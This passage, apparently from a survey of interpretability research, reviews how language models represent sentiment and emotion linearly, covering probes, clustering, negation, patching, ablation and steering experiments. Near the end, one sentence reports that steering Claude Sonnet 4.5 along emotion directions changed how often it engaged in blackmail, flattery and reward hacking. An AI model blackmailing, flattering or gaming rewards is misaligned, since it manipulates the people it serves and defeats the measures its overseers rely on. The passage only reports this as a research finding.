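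Not everyone accepts that the networks are clean. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) reports a test of 23 open models. It measures how many neurons a model must keep for each word for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The test shows how many neurons contribute to a single prediction, but it doesn't contradict the claim that each neuron has one job, and the 90 percent figure has yet to be tested directly. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also found contrary evidence in AlexNet, an older image model, where single neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the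 directions in which the activations vary most.

Even if each neuron represented a single feature, the coordinates of the residual stream need not. Elhage and colleagues cite the residual stream as a representation without a privileged basis, and Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. Sentiment probes on transformers usually take the residual stream as their input, so the unit-level hypothesis could hold for a model's neurons but not for the vectors that researchers probe.

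Even among the neurons, the 2026 evidence is about disentanglement, not completeness. A model could have one neuron for praise of acting, another for complaints about delivery and hundreds more that are just as specific, but none for the overall verdict. A linear probe could still score well by combining them. The L1 test of 2011 would be a good way to study this. One could fit sparse classifiers for sentiment and for genre to a current model's neurons, count how many neurons each uses, and compare the overlap with what chance would produce.

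## Sentiment directions in large language models

Finding a sentiment direction in a transformer's residual stream raises three questions: whether the model represents sentiment linearly, whether that representation is separate from other factors, and whether the model uses it to produce text. A probe score mainly helps answer the first.

The disentanglement hypothesis concerns encoders trained without labels, so some models test it better than others. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2024) relied mainly on the GPT-2 and Pythia families, which were trained only to predict text. Most later studies use instruction-tuned models, which are further trained on requests paired with good answers, and often on people's ratings of answers. Some of those requests may have asked for the sentiment of a review. If so, the model learned partly from sentiment labels,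 and a sentiment direction in it is weaker evidence about what a model can learn from text alone.

### A direction from sixty adjectives

Tigges and colleagues started with artificial reviews that begin "I thought this movie was", followed by a plainly positive or negative adjective. They took the residual-stream vectors at 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives and used several methods to look for a sentiment direction.

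One way to find the sentiment direction was k-means clustering, which needs no labels. The algorithm starts with two centres, assigns each vector to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The direction is the difference between the two final centres. Another way was to fit a linear probe with labels and use its weights as the direction.

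In Pythia-2.8b, clustering and the probe found nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 (an angle of 18 degrees). Random directions had cosine similarities close to zero with both. The agreement was weaker in other models: 0.79 in the smallest GPT-2, 0.69 in Qwen-1.8B, 0.48 in StableLM-3B and 0.46 (63 degrees) in Gemma-2B. In some of these models, the two directions were only related.

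Two directions can be far apart and still both track sentiment. Tigges and colleagues scored tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages by their position along each direction, kept the most extreme 0.1 percent at each end, and had GPT-4 judge their sentiment. In Gemma-2B, the clustering direction matched GPT-4's judgment on 92.8 percent of these tokens and the probe's direction on 88.6 percent. This is a lenient test because it leaves out the middle 99.8 percent of tokens. Neutral words take up most of the range between the two extremes.

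The clustering algorithm had no labels, but the people who chose the adjectives knew which were positive and picked words that differ mainly in sentiment. K-means tends to find the largest difference, which in ordinary reviews could be genre or length. Still, the result is more informative than a probe score would be, because clustering works only if sentiment is prominent, while a probe can succeed by finding a faint difference among many larger ones.

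The direction also worked better on some words than on others. In the smallest GPT-2, clusters found on adjectives classified verbs such as "loved" and "despised" perfectly in layers 1 to 11. In the same layers, accuracy was only 55 to 84 percent on sentences about a traveller walking somewhere in a good or bad mood, where an adverb expresses the sentiment.

### Negation across layers

A direction fitted to single adjectives might reflect only a word's usual sentiment, regardless of the sentence it appears in. Negation can make the sentiment of a sentence differ from that of its words. For example, "doubt" is usually negative, but "Don't doubt it" is encouraging.

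Tigges and colleagues wrote 27 prompts of this kind and recorded where the negated word's vector lay along the sentiment direction after layer 1 and after layer 10 of the smallest GPT-2. In nearly all of them it changed sides. The 2024 paper gives results for three ways of finding the direction, and the preprint, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, adds two more:

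| How they found the direction | Prompts in which the sign changed | Median size of the flip, relative to the starting value |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 100% | 86% |
| k-means clustering | 96% | 69% |
| Optimised for its effect on predictions | 96% | 107% |
| Difference between class averages | 89% | 45% |
| First principal component | 78% | 44% |

Of the 27 prompts, 96 percent is 26 and 78 percent is 21. The change went in both directions. The vector for "doubt" moved from negative to positive in "Don't doubt it", and the vector for "like" moved from positive to negative in "I don't like you".

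No linear classifier on single-word counts can handle negation like this. GPT-2's layers do the nonlinear computation and leave the result in a form that a linear probe can use, which is what Bengio and colleagues meant by unfolding. GPT-2 learned to do this without sentiment labels. The experiment is small, with one model and prompts that the researchers wrote themselves, but it is better evidence for the hypothesis than another percentage point of accuracy on film reviews, where classifiers using word counts already do well.

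### Layers, pooling and prompts

Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, probed every layer of three instruction-tuned Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used film reviews labelled positive or negative and tweets labelled with one of six emotions. Probes on the last token's vector predicted sentiment best in the middle layers, with around 90 percent accuracy. Linear probes did about as well as the more flexible classifiers, as one would expect if the models represent sentiment linearly.

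A probe takes a single vector as input, so the vectors for a text's tokens have to be reduced to one. Di Palma and colleagues tried taking the last vector, averaging all of them, taking the largest or smallest value of each unit across the text, joining the average, largest and smallest values together, and computing a weighted average. They also prompted the models directly for the sentiment, with and without examples or step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the best result of each kind.

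| Model | IMDB, last token | IMDB, best pooling | IMDB, best prompt | Emotions, last token | Emotions, best pooling | Emotions, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 90.1% | 94.0% | 69.0% | 68.3% | 78.8% | 34.8% |
| 3 billion | 91.8% | 95.2% | 93.1% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 46.5% |
| 8 billion | 92.7% | 95.8% | 94.6% | 68.9% | 86.9% | 56.1% |

The last-token probe performed worst. This fits Donnelly and Roegiest's finding that the final state of Radford and colleagues' network reflects the sentiment of the last few words more than the overall sentiment.

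On emotions, joining the average, maximum and minimum often gave the best result. Taking a maximum is a nonlinear step outside the model, so these scores are not purely evidence about linear structure in the model's own vectors. This hardly matters on IMDB, where plain averaging came within 0.05 points of the best result for every model. Each best score was selected from many combinations of layer, classifier and pooling, so it is slightly inflated.

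A probe using the smallest model's vectors classified 94 percent of reviews correctly, but the model's own answers to prompts were right only 69 percent of the time. Some of this gap may come from difficulty with the prompt itself, since the model scored exactly 50 percent when asked to reason step by step. Even so, information can be easy to decode from a model's vectors without showing up in its answers.

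The only model Di Palma and colleagues tested without instruction tuning was the base version of the smallest Llama. Its probe scored 94.5 percent on IMDB, compared with 94.0 for the tuned version, and 93.1 percent on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), compared with 94.5. Training on text alone therefore seems to have been enough to make sentiment linearly decodable, with instruction tuning adding very little. Both IMDB scores are above the 91.87 percent that Mesnil and colleagues got from weighted phrase counts, but the comparison is rough. Di Palma and colleagues tested on 7,000 IMDB reviews with a maximum length of 132, well below the usual length, and short reviews may be easier or harder to classify.

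For emotions, the best layer was among the first in several cases, and in the largest model it was the very first, where the vectors have had little processing in context. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, found that the best layer depends on the prompt. On the same collection of tweets, a last-token probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama never exceeded 57 percent accuracy when the model saw only the tweet. When the prompt also asked the model to identify the emotion, accuracy rose to 81 percent in the later layers. A model may not represent emotion at any fixed layer, since an instruction can change what the model computes.

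### Changing the tone and the audience

A sentiment probe measures only sentiment, so testing whether a model separates sentiment from other factors requires texts in which another factor varies in a controlled way. In October 2026, Du, Shi and colleagues built such a collection for *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o describe everyday events, such as a restaurant moving a reservation, each with a good and a bad outcome. GPT-4o then wrote each outcome in eight versions, one for each of four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic, restrained) and four audiences (specialists, the general public, children, peers). After filtering, 221 events remained, giving 3,536 texts (221 events × 8 versions × 2 outcomes).

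For each event and each tone or audience, they subtracted the vector of the negative text from that of the positive one:

Δ = h(positive) − h(negative).

This is close to the test with edited reviews suggested earlier, in which the differences should be parallel if sentiment has a fixed direction. Du and colleagues added up the differences for 155 events and scaled the sum to length 1 to get a shared sentiment direction B. They then tested B on 33 other events in three instruction-tuned models: Llama, Mistral and Gemma.

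The average difference over the new events was almost parallel to B, with median cosines between 0.953 and 0.975. But B accounted for only 17 to 30 percent of the squared length of a typical single difference. Removing the component along B left 83 to 91 percent of the original length.

Both can be true because the cosines are for averages and the shares are for single pairs. Write each difference as

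Δᵢ = mB + rᵢ,

where m is the shared part and the remainder rᵢ is perpendicular to B. Suppose every remainder is twice as long as the shared part. B then accounts for 1/(1 + 4) = 20 percent of the squared length, and the cosine between a single difference and B is √0.2, or about 0.45. If the remainders point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel when one averages n of them, while the shared part stays the same. The cosine between the average and B becomes

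1/√(1 + 4/n).

For n = 33, the cosine is 0.94. Each average over tones covers 33 events in four tones, or 132 differences, and for n = 132 the cosine is 0.985. Four versions of one event are not independent, so the effective n lies between 33 and 132, and the cosines that Du and colleagues measured also lie between these two values. A cosine of 0.96 therefore means that the average is stable, but not that single pairs of texts differ mainly along B.

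### What the remainder contains

The remainders contained information about tone and audience. Du and colleagues computed the average remainder for each tone and predicted the tone of a new pair from the closest average. They then repeated the test with the tone labels shuffled within each event. The original accuracy exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled results by 11 to 36 percentage points for tone, and by 5 to 33 points for audience.

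Let s be a text's sentiment, +1 for positive and −1 for negative, and let t be its tone, +1 for formal and −1 for casual. The two texts in a pair have opposite sentiments but the same tone. In the plain code (s, t), the tone cancels, and the difference is (2, 0) for every pair. In the multiplied code (s, s·t), the difference is (2, 2t), so the tone can still be read from it after removing the sentiment direction. The language models gave the second kind of result, which looks like entanglement at first sight.

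But differences in wording could also explain this, even if sentiment has its own unit. The words that distinguish a complaint from praise are different in formal and casual writing. In the restaurant example, the formal complaint describes the change as "inadequately communicated", while the casual one mentions "a confusing message". A language model has to record wording to predict what comes next. Suppose its code were (s, t, w), where w is the wording and only sentiment affects the first unit. The difference between praise and complaint would be (2, 0, w⁺ − w⁻), and the last part would still reveal the tone.

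A large remainder therefore doesn't by itself show entanglement. It may only reflect that two texts can't differ in sentiment alone. Paraphrases with the same sentiment and tone but different words would be a useful comparison. If their vectors are as far apart as the remainders are long, wording is enough to explain the remainders' size. A more direct test would hold sentiment fixed, change the tone, and measure how far the vectors move along B. They should hardly move in that direction if the representation is disentangled.

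Du and colleagues' steering experiment comes closer to such a test. Steering means adding a direction to the model's vectors while it generates text. They prompted Llama for a sentence in one tone about an event with a stated outcome, and added the direction for another tone after removing its component along B. In blind comparisons, GPT-4o chose the steered sentence as the better match for the target tone 92.8 percent of the time. The steered sentence kept the right sentiment in 150 of 152 cases, so tone can change while sentiment stays the same. However, the prompt specified the outcome, which would have helped preserve the sentiment regardless of the added direction. The steering was also strong. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the setting they used made the added vector about 78 percent as long as the original.

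### How separate two directions look

The angle between two concept directions depends on how researchers construct them. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) describes a study in which Tagliabue and others looked for a "pain direction" in 25 language models. They first subtracted the average vector of a mixed set of control sentences from the average for sentences about pain. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion, so pain looked like a separate concept. But the controls included frightening and unhappy sentences, and subtracting them had removed much of what pain shares with fear. When they measured every direction from the same neutral baseline, the cosines rose to 0.58 and 0.77.

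A similar choice affects whether sentiment counts as one factor or two. A model could have one direction running from negative to positive, or separate directions for positive and negative. Tigges and colleagues point out that the two descriptions can be equivalent. They found a direction x that distinguishes emotionally loaded words, whether positive or negative, from neutral ones. If y is the sentiment direction, x + y serves as a direction for positive sentiment and x − y as one for negative. The pair x and y spans the same plane as the pair x + y and x − y, and the geometry does not favour either description.

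In terms of ratings, y is close to polarity and x to intensity. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found a similar layout for emotions. They trained a linear classifier for every pair of emotions and used its accuracy as a distance to draw a map, so emotions that are hard to tell apart lie close together. In Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, the emotions formed a V, with neutral at the bottom, positive emotions up one arm and negative ones up the other. Psychologists get a similar shape when they plot people's ratings of how pleasant and how intense emotions are. The match with such ratings was statistically significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

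In a V, height gives the intensity and horizontal position gives the polarity, so a linear probe can recover both. On a single line from negative to positive, the probe could recover only the polarity. Choi and Weber also found some curvature that a flat map does not capture, though they consider a linear description a good approximation.

### Patching one direction

Testing whether a model uses a direction requires changing the vector inside the model and checking whether the output changes.

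In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts that match except for sentiment, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". They save the internal vectors from the run on the first prompt, then run the second prompt and swap in some of the saved values. If the prediction moves towards what the first prompt gave, those values matter. Directional patching swaps only the component along one direction d of length 1. If c₁ and c₂ are the vectors from the first and second prompts, the patched vector is

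c₂ − (c₂ · d)d + (c₁ · d)d.

With c₁ = (3, 1), c₂ = (−2, 4) and d = (1, 0), this is (3, 4). The first coordinate comes from the first prompt, and the rest of the second prompt's vector is unchanged.

Tigges and colleagues' third method, distributed alignment search, also uses patching to find a direction. It starts with some direction, measures how much patching along it changes the model's predictions, and adjusts the direction by gradient descent to increase that change. The method looks for the direction with the largest effect on the output, rather than the one that best predicts the label, as a probe does.

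They fitted all the directions to the artificial reviews and then patched them in a single layer of Pythia-1.4b, which had to complete each prompt with a verdict. For SST, they used 460 pairs of phrases that the model had already classified correctly. The table gives the share of predictions that patching reversed in the best layer for each direction.

| Direction | Artificial reviews | SST |
|---|---|---|
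| Optimised for effect | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| k-means clustering | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% |

All of the sentiment directions affect the model's predictions far more than a random direction does, so the predictions depend on them. But on real reviews, the probe's direction reversed fewer than a third as many predictions as the optimised one. A direction can therefore be good for predicting sentiment without being the one that most affects the model's predictions.

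The table exaggerates the gap because a prediction either flips or doesn't. Suppose the model relies on a direction u, and the two prompts differ only along u. Patching along another direction d then transfers a fraction (u · d)² of the difference. If the two prompts are equally far from neutral, the prediction flips at an angle of 30 degrees, where 75 percent is transferred, but not just above 45 degrees, where slightly less than half is. Tigges and colleagues also measured the average change in the difference between the model's scores for "Positive" and "Negative", with 100 percent meaning a full reversal. On SST this was 47.0 percent for the optimised direction and 30.8 percent for the probe's, a much smaller gap than in the table.

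Patching along the optimised direction can also give misleading results. For example, a unit a might be 1 for the first prompt and −1 for the second but have no effect on the output, while another unit b strongly affects the output but is 0 for both. Patching along (1, 1)/√2 turns the second prompt's vector (−1, 0) into (0, 1). This switches on b, which neither prompt had done, and the prediction may change although the model uses neither unit to judge sentiment. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge a risk of this kind, as well as the risk of overfitting. A direction fitted to a few artificial sentences also worked on SST, which is some reassurance. Fitting two or three dimensions instead of one reduced the share of SST predictions reversed, to 49.0 and 39.4 percent respectively, which suggests that the two kinds of text share mostly a single direction.

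### Removing the direction

Directional ablation replaces a vector's component along the sentiment direction with that component's average over many texts, so that it no longer varies with sentiment. Tigges and colleagues did this in Pythia-2.8b at every token and in every layer, using the direction optimised for effect. On SST reviews that the model had classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100 to 62 percent. Since guessing gives 50 percent, the ablation removed about three quarters of the accuracy above chance. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than one point. On whole IMDB reviews, ablating the sentiment direction reduced accuracy from 100 to 57 percent.

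Donnelly and Roegiest found almost no loss without the sentiment neuron, but they removed it only from the input of a probe that they then refitted. Ablation inside the network involves no refitting of the rest of the model. The Pythia result also concerns the optimised direction. Given the patching results, removing a linear probe's direction might well do less damage.

Part of the effect came from punctuation. Removing the direction only at commas reduced accuracy on SST to 82 percent, and this drop was nearly half of the total loss. The model seems to collect the sentiment of a clause at the comma and use it later. In short stories about two characters who love or hate parties, patching the phrases that state the preference changed the score gap by 38 percent, compared with 37 percent for patching only the commas and full stops. When Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences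 after each preference, the full stops became more important, and with 22 extra tokens they mattered more than the phrases. Much of the sentiment is stored at earlier tokens, which helps to explain why the last token was a poor choice for Di Palma and colleagues' probes.

Researchers can also use the sentiment direction to steer the text a model generates. Tigges and colleagues gave the smallest GPT-2 model the start of an enthusiastic review and subtracted increasing multiples of the direction from its activations as it continued the text. The continuations became steadily more negative while remaining fairly coherent.

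### Emotion directions and sentiment judgements

Khan, Ather and colleagues used stricter controls in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (November 2026). They studied two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They used comments labelled with emotions to compute eight directions, including joy, gratitude, anger and fear. Each direction was the average vector for one emotion minus the average for the others. They then tested whether these directions affect how the models classify sentiment.

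The eight emotion directions contain a good deal of information about sentiment. A probe given only a text's positions along these directions classified tweets from the TweetEval collection with 88.7 percent accuracy in the smaller model and 90.7 percent in the larger, compared with 91.7 and 93.5 percent for a probe given the full vector. The gap was wider on SST-2, the two-class version of the Treebank, where the emotion probe scored 81.9 and 79.1 percent and the full-vector probe scored 89.1 and 91.3 percent.

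Removing the space spanned by the eight emotion directions from one layer lowered accuracy on TweetEval by more than nine percentage points in both models, while removing a random space of the same dimension lowered it by less than one. But this comparison is unfair because the vectors have large components along the emotion directions. Measured by squared length, removing these directions changed the vectors about six times as much as removing random ones in the smaller model, and more than twenty times as much in the larger model. Khan and colleagues therefore removed only part of the emotion component from each text, so that the change was the same size as the one from removing a random space.

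The extra loss from removing emotion directions then shrank to 2.39 points in the smaller model and 1.10 in the larger. On SST-2 it was 0.66 and 0.57 points, about four texts out of 600. Khan and colleagues ran eight such comparisons, including a variant of the directions on each collection. If each of eight independent tests had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 34 percent, so they applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. All four effects on TweetEval remained significant, but none on SST-2 did. The finding therefore depends on one collection of tweets, though these results don't rule out an effect on SST-2.

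The TweetEval effects also cannot establish that the models use emotion to judge sentiment, because removing the emotion directions removes much of the sentiment direction too. Between 41 and 67 percent of the squared length of the sentiment direction lay inside the emotion space, compared with about 1 percent or less for random spaces.

The variant directions showed that removing one component can change a cosine greatly. In both models, a single component accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation among neutral texts, and the emotion directions contained some of it. Khan and colleagues combined the eight emotion directions into one that runs from negative to positive emotions. In the smaller model, removing the neutral component raised this direction's cosine with the TweetEval sentiment direction from 0.08 to 0.72. Probe accuracy barely changed, falling from 88.7 to 88.0 percent.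 Steering with the combined direction initially affected the model's sentiment scores less than the strongest of 50 random directions did, but after the removal it affected them more than any of the 50.

These losses are small compared with the fall from 100 to 62 percent in Pythia. The experiments differ in that Tigges and colleagues intervened in every layer, removed the whole component, and used a direction optimised for effect. The number of layers may matter most. Maheswaran and Desarkar found that patching emotions in Llama and Gemma models succeeded only when it covered several consecutive layers, which suggests that the information is spread over many layers.

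The best-known work on emotion directions is a 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and others at Anthropic. According to Barenholtz, the researchers had the model write short stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion, and computed a direction for each emotion from the model's own vectors. The directions predicted what a character was feeling. Choi and Weber report that the directions were organised by pleasantness and intensity, and that steering the model along them changed how often it engaged in blackmail, flattery and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). Claude has had extensive training on feedback, so the study can't show what a model learns from text alone.

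Barenholtz tested how much of the decoding needs a language model. The original stories were not available, so he used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written from the same instructions. He represented each story by the average of ordinary word vectors, which are the same in every context, so word order had no effect. Directions computed from these averages picked the right emotion for 41 to 51 percent of the stories on new topics, compared with about 8 percent for guessing. Even the vectors for the emotions' names, used as directions without any stories, picked the right emotion for 28 to 33 percent. A story about grief uses words that often occur near "grief", whether or not the word itself appears.

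The stories differ, so these figures don't measure how much better Claude's own vectors are. They do show that leaving out an emotion's name doesn't rule out an explanation based on word associations. The Anthropic study also included scenarios in which a single quantity changes while the wording stays almost the same, and Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors can't be tested on these. He expects the best evidence about the model itself to come from such scenarios and from steering.
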